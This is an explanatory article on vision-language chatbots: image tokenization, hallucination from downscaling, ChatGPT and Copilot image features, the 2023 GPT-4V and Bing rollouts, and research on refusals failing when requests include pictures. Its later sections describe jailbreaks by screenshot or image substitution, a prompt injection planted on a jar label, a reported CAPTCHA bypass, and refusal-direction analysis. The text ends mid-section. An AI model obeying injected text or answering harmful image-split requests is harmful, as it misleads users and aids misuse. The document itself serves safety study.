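# Chatbots That Answer from Photos, and the New Ways They Fail

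## How a chatbot turns a photo into an answer

A chatbot with image input can answer questions about pictures as well as text. A user can photograph the inside of a refrigerator, upload the photo to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and ask what to cook. The chatbot typically lists what is on the shelves and proposes a meal. This example dates back to the first demonstrations of the feature in 2023. The reply comes from a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in text. Such models are now the norm. Every model in ChatGPT accepts images, on both free and paid plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*.

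Image input has also brought failures that text-only chatbots did not have. A chatbot may misread the photo of the refrigerator, or describe a photo that the user never sent. It may work out where the user lives, follow an instruction printed on a cereal box, or answer a harmful question that it would have refused in typed form. Knowing what the software does with the photo helps explain these failures.

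### From pixels to tokens

OpenAI does not publish the design of its models. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave "no further details about the architecture", as Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* noted. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The company's current developer guide explains how it resizes images and what it charges for them, but not what happens inside the model.

An open model is the best place to see how a chatbot turns a photo into an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, and described it in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is simple enough to follow with pencil and paper, and researchers still study how it works in 2026. Because the model is old and small, its numbers help explain the mechanism but are a poor guide to how well current products perform.

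Suppose the refrigerator photo is 3,360 pixels wide and 2,520 high. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, so the software adds blank strips to make the photo square and then shrinks it (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). In this case, it shrinks the square to a tenth of its width and height. It then divides the result into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. The blank strips take up 144 of these, leaving 432 for the photo.

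The patches then go to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into lists of numbers. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of its 196 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained on a very large set of web pictures and their captions. The encoder mixes information between patches layer by layer, so the list for a patch of plain white cardboard also reflects the milk carton around it.

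These lists are still in the encoder's own format, which a language model cannot use. A small connecting network, the projector, converts them. In the first LLaVA the conversion was a single multiplication, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes as

$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{Z}_v$$

where Z is the encoder's output for the picture, W is a table of learned weights, and H is the result, in the same format that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the single multiplication with a two-layer network. Each patch comes out as a list of 4,096 numbers in the smaller version of the model, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). Such a list is a visual token: it stands for one patch of the picture, and the model processes it alongside the tokens of the text, which are words or pieces of words.

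The projector has to learn this conversion, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the developers freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the projector, using pictures with captions, until the language model can reproduce the captions from the visual tokens. In the second, they train the projector and the language model together on requests and example answers, most of them about pictures. Adding vision to an existing language model takes fairly little computing. LLaVA-1.5 needed 558,000 examples for the first stage and 665,000 for the second, and the whole training took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

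The language model receives one long row of tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first, then the picture, then the user's question (*LLaVA-Mini*, 2025). The question "What can I cook with this?" takes up fewer than ten tokens, while the photo takes up 576. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it, including what it has already written. Jonathan May of the University of Southern California told Scientific American about GPT-4, "There isn't a database of answers that these models are pulling from." LLaVA-1.5 also has no step that compares the finished sentence with the photo.

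### What shrinking removes

Suppose the user also asks whether the milk is still good. The date stamp on the carton is 80 pixels wide in the original photo. After the tenfold reduction it is 8 pixels wide, which is narrower than a single patch. If the stamp has ten characters, each gets less than one pixel. The digits are lost before the image reaches the encoder, so a better language model could not recover them.

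The model may give a date anyway, because a date is likely to come next in a sentence about a milk carton. That would be a hallucination, a confident statement that the picture does not support. Listing eggs in a refrigerator that has none would be another.

Liu and colleagues suspected that models also learn to make up details when training captions describe things too fine to see in low-resolution images. They report that hallucination in long descriptions fell markedly when they gave the model larger pictures. The idea is plausible, though the gains were small on POPE, a standard test that asks whether a given object is in the picture. The larger of their two models went from 87.1 to 87.5 on randomly selected objects and from 84.5 to 85.0 on the hardest selection. Recognizing objects big enough to name may not require the extra pixels.

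To take in larger pictures without building a new encoder, they cut the photo into tiles of the size the encoder expects, encoded each tile separately and joined the results. They also added a shrunken copy of the whole photo, since a tile boundary can run through the milk carton. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about pictures, one version of the model scored 35.1 with the copy and 31.9 without it. A successor, LLaVA-NeXT, works the same way and can use up to 2,880 visual tokens per picture, in five groups of 576, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT can take in a photo 672 pixels across, in which the date stamp would be 16 pixels wide, or slightly more than one patch.

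Commercial models have gone much further. OpenAI's developer guide gives each model's rules in enough detail to calculate how many tokens the refrigerator photo would use. Recent models divide an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while GPT-4o, an older model, counts tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The token figures for OpenAI's models are the numbers it bills, which may differ from what the models process internally. For GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model on general sale, the billed figure includes a 20 percent markup.

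| Model and setting | Photo after resizing (pixels) | Width of the date stamp (pixels) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 252, plus padding | 8 | 576 |
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1,024 × 768 | 24 | 765 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 12 | 231 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 1,830 × 1,370 | about 44 | just under 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 3,360 × 2,520 | 80 | 9,954 |

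The last row shows the default for developers who use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI discloses less about the ChatGPT app. Its FAQ says that ChatGPT resizes images before analyzing them, but not to what dimensions.

The main reason to shrink a photo is to save money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so the refrigerator photo costs about ten cents at full size and a quarter of a cent at low detail. But low detail can reduce accuracy and raise the total cost. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports a test of 1,730 exam-style questions in picture form, on which GPT-5.5 got 65.2 percent right at low detail and 79.0 percent at the automatic setting. Low detail also cost more per question, 5.1 cents against 4.5, because the model wrote longer reasoning before it answered. OpenRouter sells access to these models and ran each test once,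 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

A newer remedy is to let the model crop, enlarge and rotate the photo while it reasons. OpenAI released two models that could do this, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. The model calls a tool that cuts a piece out of the uploaded picture. The piece then goes through the encoder as a new image, and its visual tokens join the row. If the piece is 336 pixels wide, even an encoder as limited as LLaVA-1.5's would get the date stamp at its full 80 pixels, spread over nearly six patches. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports 95.7 percent on V*, a test of finding small things in large pictures. It also reports that the models still made basic mistakes of perception, and that several attempts at one problem could produce different answers.

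OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT but kept the method. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* warns that small fields such as phone numbers tend to degrade first when an image is shrunk. For pages where a person would zoom in, it recommends Code Interpreter, which lets the model run short programs on the picture. GPT-6 Astra also supports the tool. Zooming cannot recover detail the camera missed, and the model first has to pick the right spot to enlarge.

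### Two layers of protection

Companies also want their chatbots to refuse some requests, and they rely on two layers of protection. The first is refusal training, in which developers show the model many harmful requests together with the refusals they want. The training adjusts the model's weights until it produces refusals of its own. The second is the system-level safeguard, a filter or monitor outside the model that checks what goes in or comes out.

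Microsoft (2026), in its Transparency Note for the consumer version of Copilot, says it fine-tunes the models for safety and also runs classifiers, smaller models that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. When a user sends a prompt, several classifiers check it along with the earlier conversation and the system message (Microsoft's term for the system prompt). If the prompt passes, the system selects whether to search the web and which language model should reply, and more classifiers check the reply. Microsoft mostly describes its classifiers as sorting text. It lists a separate tool for pictures, which scans uploads for child sexual abuse imagery, and it reports what the tool finds to the US clearing house for such cases.

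OpenAI's guide gives a milder example of the outer layer. The company's system blocks uploads of CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The picture never reaches the model, so the refusal does not depend on the model's judgment.

Refusal training and filters fail in different ways. Refusal training works only when the model recognizes a request as harmful, and a request that arrives partly as visual tokens may look quite unlike the typed ones in the training examples. A filter works independently of the model, but it catches only what its builders trained it to catch. The system message is a weaker third safeguard because it is just more text in the same row of tokens, and it works only if the model follows it. Microsoft warns that its safeguards may occasionally fail because the models behind Copilot are probabilistic.

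A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a bookshop might train its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer who gets the ending by presenting the question as a quiz has jailbroken the chatbot.

In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Suppose a jar in the refrigerator carries small print telling any AI assistant to recommend that brand of sauce. If the chatbot then includes the sauce in every recipe, the manufacturer has injected a prompt, and the user may never notice. This is possible because the developer's instructions, the words on the jar and the user's question all reach the language model in the same format, as a single row of tokens, and the model has to have learned which of them to treat as instructions.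 In its note, Microsoft warns people who build or use agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, that "malicious hidden instructions" may deceive them.

### What ChatGPT and Copilot accept

ChatGPT users can attach PNG, JPEG and non-animated GIF files of up to 20 megabytes each. Free users can upload three files a day, and the general limit is 80 files every three hours, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. Users can also attach videos, but OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT may not analyze the entire video.

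As of late 2026, ChatGPT can also answer from live video through its older real-time voice mode, Advanced. Subscribers can point a phone camera at the refrigerator and talk about what is in it, or share the phone's screen. The newer mode, Live, can listen and speak at the same time, but it accepts only still images, not video or a shared screen. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI will retire Advanced on December 11, 2026, and switch its users to Live. Those users will lose video and screen sharing unless OpenAI adds them to Live by then.

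OpenAI keeps the video clips from Advanced for 30 days. If the user deletes the chat, OpenAI deletes the clips within 30 days, unless it needs them for security, safety or legal reasons or the user had already shared them for training. It trains on audio and video clips only if the user chooses to share them. OpenAI may train on transcripts and other files from the conversation when a separate setting is on.

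OpenAI's list of stated weaknesses reads like a guide to what can go wrong with a refrigerator:

- ChatGPT may count objects only approximately, so a dozen eggs may come out as ten.
- It may misread text that is rotated or upside down, and it handles Japanese or Korean labels less well than Latin ones.
- Small print gives it trouble, for the reason that the date stamp shows.
- It struggles with panoramic and fisheye pictures, and with tasks that depend on exact positions, such as reading a chessboard.

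OpenAI adds that the model is unsuitable for specialized medical images such as CT scans and that it may describe a picture wrongly. The model does not process a photo's file name or its metadata, the hidden record that can include when and where the photo was taken. It has to infer the time and place from the picture or the conversation.

Microsoft's Copilot also accepts uploaded photos, which Microsoft deletes within 30 days after the conversation ends. Its live feature, Copilot Vision, works during a voice conversation. The user selects "Share screen" and then chooses an app, a browser page or, on a phone, the camera. On Windows a user can share up to two apps at a time, and an outline marks what Copilot can access. Copilot answers questions about the content and may highlight part of the screen. It cannot analyze copy-protected material or content that Microsoft classes as harmful. Vision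 is off until the user starts it, and individuals need a Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Microsoft.

Microsoft recently changed its stated policy on what Copilot Vision stores. In a version of its help page from August 2026, Microsoft promised that it retained no images and deleted all images and audio when a session ended. Under the version from late September, Microsoft can keep session data for up to 47 hours so that users can send feedback, and then deletes it if they send none. Under both versions, Microsoft does not train on the images, and a transcript of the conversation stays in the user's history until the user deletes it.

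The workplace edition also combines the shared picture with the user's documents, emails and meetings. Microsoft says this edition processes a shared screen or camera feed as a series of images, each in effect another photo like the one of the refrigerator. It answers by voice only, cannot read videos or animated GIFs, and may respond about the wrong window if the user switches too fast. Microsoft deletes the audio and video after 48 hours and says the feature does not infer sensitive attributes such as race or emotion.

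Neither edition of Copilot Vision can click, type or scroll, so a sentence planted on a web page might distort Vision's spoken advice but could not make Vision send anything. Other parts of Copilot can act for the user. Copilot Cowork drafts and sends email, schedules meetings and manages files, and Microsoft relies on the user to review and approve the sensitive steps.

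## The refrigerator demonstration and the first public releases, 2023

The refrigerator example comes from Andrew Mayne, an OpenAI engineer who also became the company's science communicator after about two years there. Shortly before GPT-4 launched in March 2023, he needed a way to show reporters what was new about it. Researchers described progress with scores on tests such as MMLU, a collection of 14,000 multiple-choice questions, but Mayne recalls in *GPT-4 Vision Refrigerator Demo* that such scores bored people.

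GPT-4 could take in far more text at once than earlier models, about 32,000 tokens against roughly 2,000 for GPT-3, and unlike them it could also take in pictures. Mayne wanted one simple example of what it could do with a picture. Late one night he got hungry, opened his refrigerator and remembered an old demonstration of IBM's Watson, which could suggest a recipe from a list of ingredients. Rather than listing his ingredients, he photographed the shelves and asked GPT-4 what he could make. The model gave him several ideas, his managers liked the example, and OpenAI used it in the launch.

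Mayne thinks the refrigerator demonstration worked because people could see the point without a technical background. It also suited the model. Mazes and *Where's Waldo?* pictures were harder than people expected, he explains, because they require a search, while the model had to infer the gist of a scene. The gist is enough to suggest a meal. Many suggestions are acceptable, and a cook who gets a decent recipe may never notice that the model overlooked an ingredient. In the summer of 2023, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School gave Microsoft's Bing chatbot a photo of condiments in a refrigerator. It proposed "whipped cream soda" and a "creamy jalapeño sauce", according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Neither suggestion is easy to mark right or wrong. The demonstration showed that a model could do something useful with a photo, but it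 didn't measure how often the model would misread one.

The refrigerator example spread immediately. Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, used it on launch day, March 14, in *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023). The company promised that its new assistant would correctly identify what was in a refrigerator and work out what to cook. OpenAI's customer story *Be My Eyes* uses nearly the same words, so the two companies probably shared publicity material. The example also appeared in The Week's *Will GPT-4 change the world?* and in a New York Times guide that The Irish Times reprinted as *Ten ways ChatGPT-4 is impressive if still flawed* (2023). Mayne now calls his example "basically a cliché".

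### Why ChatGPT users had to wait

Readers of these articles could not try the feature themselves. At launch, ChatGPT's paying subscribers could use GPT-4 only with text, and image input was a research preview, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*. OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), and the guide in The Irish Times puts the date in August. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, and GPT-4V is OpenAI's name for GPT-4 with vision.) ChatGPT users began to get image input on September 25, 2023, about thirteen months after training ended.

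OpenAI did not release any part of GPT-4 for the first seven of those months. It spent six months adjusting how the model behaved and engaged more than 50 experts for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail before others do. Microsoft joined in from the late summer of 2022, testing GPT-4 without additional safeguards to find out what harmful responses it would give. By the launch, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked, so the safeguards for text were already imperfect before the public could add pictures.

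After March, only image input remained unreleased. At the launch, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company was working with one partner to get it "ready for prime time", according to Øresund Startups' *Be My eyes teams up with Open AI making ChatGPT better*. Part of the remaining work concerned faces, because the model could name some public figures from a photo, and Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in the Deccan Herald article that the company was still working out how to handle this and other safety concerns in the summer.

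Pictures also brought a risk that the earlier work on text had not covered. A harmless photo and a harmless sentence can together form a harmful request, and a system that checks each separately may pass both. OpenAI collected new examples of such combinations and used them to train the model to refuse them.

OpenAI presented the slow release as a matter of principle, saying that gradual access gave it time to improve its safeguards. A shortage of computing power may also have contributed. In March OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" in serving GPT-4 to subscribers, though it did not give this as a reason for holding back image input.

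### The Be My AI pilot

The only partner was Be My Eyes, which first called its assistant Virtual Volunteer and later Be My AI. A small group of its employees began testing the assistant in early February 2023, before the launch, and nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried it from March to early August. Testers took a photo with a phone, received a description and could ask follow-up questions or switch to a human volunteer for a second opinion.

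By August the testers had given feedback on more than 10,000 sessions, according to Be My Eyes' *Introducing*. On August 14 the company began inviting iPhone users from its waiting list, starting with those who had waited longest. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. On the day of the ChatGPT release, the company reported over 19,000 testers in *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023).

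The pilot therefore lasted about half a year, but nearly all the testers joined in the last six weeks. OpenAI's figures come to between one and two descriptions per tester per day. Lonergan (2023) reports five or six uses a day. This higher figure may include follow-up questions or leave out people who had stopped using the app.

Some testers found the assistant much better than earlier software. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, used it in a hotel bathroom to tell the shampoo, conditioner and shower gel dispensers apart. It also told him how much each bottle held and described the tiles. But it once confidently described buttons that a remote control did not have, and it told another tester about a menu item that did not exist.

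These are hallucinations, and blind users have difficulty catching them. Someone who cannot see the menu may order the dish and learn of the mistake from the waiter, or may choose something else and never learn of it. Testers' reports probably left out many such errors. OpenAI wrote that hallucinations and errors became rarer and less severe during the pilot, and that testers noticed that the system read printed text better. It gave no error rates from the pilot, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

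Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredient lists for allergens or cross a street. A recipe suggestion like the one in the refrigerator demonstration may still be useful if the assistant misreads a jar, but the same mistake could kill someone with a peanut allergy. Testers objected when the app began to obscure or omit faces, a restriction that Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) attributes to privacy considerations.

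OpenAI ran a separate three-month trial for developers, with more than a thousand testers. It studied samples of their traffic from July and August to learn how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs. In a fifth of the sampled prompts, testers asked for a general description or explanation, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Others wanted a diagnosis or advice about medication. OpenAI used what it learned to revise its tests and safeguards.

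### Bing Chat came first

OpenAI was still gathering this traffic when Microsoft released image input to the public. On July 18, 2023, Microsoft began to roll out Visual Search in Chat, which ran on GPT-4, in its search engine's chatbot, Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot). In *Furthering our AI ambitions*, Mehdi and Spataro (2023) wrote that the feature "lets anyone upload images", and suggested asking for lunch ideas from the contents of a fridge. Microsoft repeated the suggestion soon afterwards in *Celebrating 6 months of the new AI powered Bing*. ChatGPT's version arrived about ten weeks after Bing's, at first only for paying customers.

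About three months after the Bing chatbot's debut in February, Microsoft had announced that it was starting work on image uploads. In June a few people, Mollick among them, found the feature in their chatbot without notice. Competition may have influenced the timing of Microsoft's release. Google had added its own image search tool, Google Lens, to its Bard chatbot a week earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Now Supports Visual Search* (2023).

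In their announcement, Mehdi and Spataro promised high standards of security, privacy and responsible AI in general terms, but named no safeguard specific to pictures. However, some early users who uploaded a picture saw the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". A Microsoft spokesperson declined to share technical details of the blurring, though the company said it was working closely with OpenAI on safe deployment.

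Microsoft gave a fuller account in a description of its safeguards last updated in February 2024. It said its software tried to blur every face before sending a picture to the model, using clues in the picture to decide where to blur. Microsoft also scanned uploads for child sexual abuse imagery, ran classifiers for harmful text, and used a system prompt, measures similar to those it now describes for Copilot. People needed a Microsoft account for full access, which made it easier for the company to act against misuse.

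This account dates from seven months after the release, so it does not establish which of these measures were in place on the first day, though the early messages about blurred faces are evidence that one of them was. Text classifiers can also miss a harmful request sent as a picture of words, unless other software first converts the picture to text. Microsoft did not describe such a step for images, but OpenAI did in September.

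It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's preparation had reached Bing by July. OpenAI reported that early versions of GPT-4V behaved differently from the version it launched in September, which had additional refusal training. Microsoft identified its model only as GPT-4. Bing's users may have had a version without some of that training, protected mainly by Microsoft's filters. Some weaknesses were already visible before the ChatGPT release. A Princeton researcher had got the image tool to solve a CAPTCHA.

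### Testing whether pictures weakened the text safeguards

On September 25, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers would get image input over the next two weeks. *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (OpenAI, 2023) invited them to photograph their fridge and pantry and ask what was for dinner. The feature used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that could accept images. The system card published the same day covers only the GPT-4 version.

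OpenAI found that GPT-4V refused harmful typed requests about as reliably as the text-only model. It also tested, in two ways, whether users could get around those refusals by moving part of the request into a picture.

For the first, OpenAI turned each of a large collection of known text jailbreaks into a screenshot of the same words. The bookshop chatbot, for example, must not reveal how a novel ends. If a customer types a trick question, a filter that searches for suspicious phrasing may catch it. If the customer uploads a picture of that question, the filter has no typed words to search, and the model receives the question as visual tokens. OpenAI acknowledged that text-based rules for finding jailbreaks become infeasible in this case, and that it had to rely on the model's own ability to read the picture.

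OpenAI nevertheless added a filter. Optical character recognition software converts printed words in each uploaded image into text, and a moderation tool scores that text for harmful content. OpenAI also checks the typed part of the prompt. In a test on screenshots, the refusal-trained model and these checks together refused 100 percent of harmful requests, which was OpenAI's internal target. OpenAI described the test set as screenshots of "a text refusal dataset". That dataset may not be the same as its collection of known jailbreaks, and a plain harmful request is usually easier to recognize than a disguised one.

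Screenshots also suit this kind of filter because their words are in clear print. Once the software has read the words, they can be filtered like any other text.

For the second test, OpenAI took the questions it had used to test GPT-4 on subjects such as self-harm and violent or erotic material, and replaced some of the words with pictures of what they meant. In the bookshop, a customer might ask how a story ends but show the novel's cover instead of typing its title. Character recognition is of little use if the picture contains no writing, so the model has to combine the picture with the rest of the sentence, work out what the customer wants and then recognize that it should refuse.

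OpenAI used the same method to make training examples. It replaced words in existing requests for illicit advice with pictures from the web, and human reviewers discarded any requests whose meaning had changed. It also varied the system messages so that the model would learn to refuse under different standing instructions. After this training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. When it didn't refuse, its answer may still have been useless to the person asking.

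The wording of the refusals improved less. OpenAI counted only short refusals as correct in style, and their share rose from 44.4 to 72.2 percent for requests for illicit advice. The card gives no figure for how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests, which matters because a chatbot that refused every request would also reach 100 percent.

### The limits of a perfect score

A perfect score on a fixed set of requests is compatible with failures on similar ones. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of requests of a certain kind, and testers pick *n* of them at random. The chance that the system refuses them all is

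$$P(\text{perfect score}) = (1-p)^n$$

OpenAI did not report how many screenshots it used. If it used 300, a system that failed once in a thousand times would still get a perfect score in about three of four tests, and one that failed once in a hundred times would do so in about one of twenty. The Be My AI testers alone requested 25,000 descriptions a day. Hardly any of those requests would have been harmful, but at that rate public use can quickly exceed the size of a test.

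The formula also assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the testers, which is the weaker assumption. OpenAI's collection contained only jailbreaks it already knew about, and people who want to get around a refusal can respond to each failed attempt by trying something that isn't in the test set. If a company keeps adjusting its system until it meets a target on one set, the final score will tend to overstate how well the system handles new requests. OpenAI did not say whether it had set aside some screenshots to check for this.

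Microsoft noted that red teaming can reveal specific risks, but that users would have millions of different kinds of conversations, in which the meaning of a message depends on earlier ones. To cover more of them, it had a program play the user in simulated conversations with Bing's chatbot, based on templates written by experts. Microsoft refined GPT-4's instructions until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers, then had it label the harmful conversations. This method can produce far more test conversations than people could write, but it still starts from the kinds of harm that the experts thought to include.

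Human red teamers can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. Those who examined GPT-4V found errors on foods, chemicals and medical scans, and also found that the order of pictures could affect its answers. When they showed it state flags and asked which state to move to, it favored whichever flag came first, even after they reversed the order. Counting refusals would not have revealed this, because the question is harmless and the model was right to answer it. OpenAI expected broad use to uncover "many more such vulnerabilities".

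## Why refusals learned from text failed on pictures and speech, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* reported that Bing Chat read a CAPTCHA it had just refused to read, after a user put the same puzzle in a different context. Researchers have since found a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which a model that refuses a typed harmful request will often answer it when part of the request is a picture.

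Refusals learned from text may have failed on pictures for three reasons. Refusal training may have covered only text, while the models' abilities extended to pictures. The visual tokens of harmful content may also land far from where the language model represents danger. Finally, there may be too many possible pictures, since pixels vary almost continuously and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. All three explanations could be true at once, but each calls for a different repair.

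### The same request with and without a picture

To measure the size of the problem, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, gave four open models and two commercial ones 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and counted the refusals. Each request came in two versions, one entirely typed and the other split between text and a picture, as when the bookshop's customer shows a novel's cover instead of typing its title.

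| Model | Refused when typed (%) | Refused with a picture (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6 | 0.6 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 |

All six models refused less often when there was a picture. The two LLaVA models had refused fewer than half of the typed requests, and their refusal rates fell below 5 percent with pictures. The other four started much higher but still fell by 22 to 32 percentage points. Chatbots such as ChatGPT add system-level safeguards, so these rates don't measure how often a finished product would fail.

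A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request doesn't always give a harmful answer. When LLaVA-1.5 was later tested on a second collection, VLGuard, it refused only 8 percent of the harmful requests, yet a separate classifier judged 95 percent of its answers harmless. On MM-SafetyBench, the same classifier judged 61 percent of its answers harmless. The refusal rates are better evidence of how the models treat the two versions than of how much harm the models would do.

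Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models refused less often because they didn't understand the requests. A model that doesn't recognize the novel on the cover, for example, has no reason to refuse, so its answer wouldn't show that a safeguard had failed. The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each harmful request, and these models classified 97 and 98 percent of the pairs as having the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the answers the open models gave when they didn't refuse. Between 83 percent (for LLaVA-1.5) and 98 percent (for Qwen2.5-VL) of those answers addressed the harmful request at least in part.

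That answers most of the objection. For three of the four models, most of the unrefused answers fully addressed the request. The evidence is weakest for LLaVA-NeXT, where 69 percent of the answers addressed the request only partly and 25 percent fully, because a partial answer could come from a model that had only half understood.

### Abilities that outgrew the refusal training

Mismatched generalization is the idea that a model's abilities spread further than its refusals. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to earlier work by Wei and colleagues on why safety training fails. Developers often add vision to a language model that has already had refusal training in text. The combined model learns to read labels and name objects, but unless the new examples include refusals, it gets no practice in declining a request that comes with a picture.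 The bookshop's chatbot may have trained on thousands of typed questions about endings but none in which a photo of the cover replaced the title.

If this were the whole story, extra safety training in text would do little for pictures. Balaji and colleagues tested that with a method called unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers it would otherwise give. The training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

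$$\mathcal{L} = -\eta_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \eta_r \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \eta_u D_{\text{KL}}$$

Each 𝓛 on the right is large when the model is unlikely to give that kind of answer. The minus sign therefore makes harmful answers less likely, while the second term makes refusals more likely. The last term penalizes drift from the original model's answers to ordinary questions, so that the model keeps its other abilities. The three η's set the weight of each term.

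After unlearning with text alone, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only 0.4 percent of requests with harmful pictures, so the training carried over from text to pictures. It carried over less well from pictures to text, since after unlearning with pictures alone, the model still gave harmful answers to 13.9 percent of harmful typed requests.

When Balaji and colleagues presented the same requests as words inside a picture, between 58 and 69 percent of the suppressed behavior came back in three models that connect vision and language in different ways. They conclude that the training had mostly taught the models when to refuse and had left the harmful knowledge in place. OpenAI's perfect score on screenshots in 2023 is consistent with this, because OpenAI had also trained its model on requests with pictures and put a text-reading filter in front of it.

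There was already a reason to be wary of good results from text-only training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, noticed that many picture tests give the harm away in their typed part. Suppose the bookshop tests its chatbot with a picture of the cover and the typed question "How does this novel end?", but the question also includes the title. The chatbot can refuse without using the picture at all. They define such a leak as a harmful pair for which

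$$J(T, I) = J(T)$$

where T is the text, I is the image and J is the verdict of a safety classifier. The classifier reaches the same verdict whether or not it gets the picture. In four collections, it flagged between 31 and 91 percent of the pairs as harmful, and in each collection nearly all of those were also harmful on the text alone. The difference was always less than one percentage point.

To remove the leaks, the researchers built a test of 2,241 pairs, each with a neutral question that becomes harmful only when combined with its picture. GPT-4o wrote many of the harmful questions and descriptions of suitable pictures, then reworded the questions until nothing in them sounded harmful. Some of the pictures came from an image generator and others from existing collections. The researchers reviewed the final set by hand. They counted an answer as safe if it refused or gave a proper warning.

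Text-only training had brought LLaVA-1.5 to safety rates of about 96 percent or more on three older collections. On VLSBench, it raised the model's rate from 7 percent to only 14 percent, while comparable training with pictures and text raised it to 21 percent. Even the best method that used pictures reached only 35 percent, leaving most of the problem unsolved.

A newer model, Qwen2-VL, gave a different result. Text-only training raised its score from 14 percent to 67 percent, while training with pictures raised it to 78 percent. Text alone therefore produced more than four-fifths of the improvement, on a test designed to make text insufficient. Mismatched generalization seems to be a matter of degree, and a model that connects pictures and words better may also apply more of the refusals it learned from text to pictures. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, which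 scored 21 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50 percent. Developers' current image safety scores come from different tests.

If the typed part of a request gave away the harm, the models would have found the picture version easier to refuse, so the true drop in refusals would be larger than the table above shows. Such leaks matter more when someone claims to have fixed the problem, because a fix can score very well on a leaky test by making the model more sensitive to words.

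### Where harmful pictures land inside the model

Mismatched generalization describes what went wrong in training. To learn what happens when the model fails to refuse, Zhang and colleagues examined the numbers inside the four open models. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each of its layers replaces every list with a new one. The researchers used the last token's list at one chosen layer as a summary of the whole request. They averaged the summaries of harmless typed requests, then did the same for harmful typed requests that the model had refused. Subtracting the first average from the second gave a direction that points from requests the model answers toward requests it refuses.

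They next estimated how far along this direction a request must lie before the model refuses. They took 20 harmless requests, pushed each summary along the direction while the model was working, and searched for the smallest push that produced a refusal. The median of these pushes is the threshold τ. Typed requests and requests with pictures each got a threshold of their own, but the direction always came from text. The position of a request x with a picture is then

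$$\delta(x) = \langle e(x) - \mu,\ d \rangle - \tau$$

Here e(x) is the summary of the request, μ is the average summary of harmless requests with pictures, and d is the direction. The term in angle brackets is how far the request lies from that average along d. If δ is positive, the request is past the threshold and the model should refuse. If the threshold is 10, the model refuses a harmful request that reaches 12 but answers one that reaches 6, even though that request lies further along d than a harmless one would.

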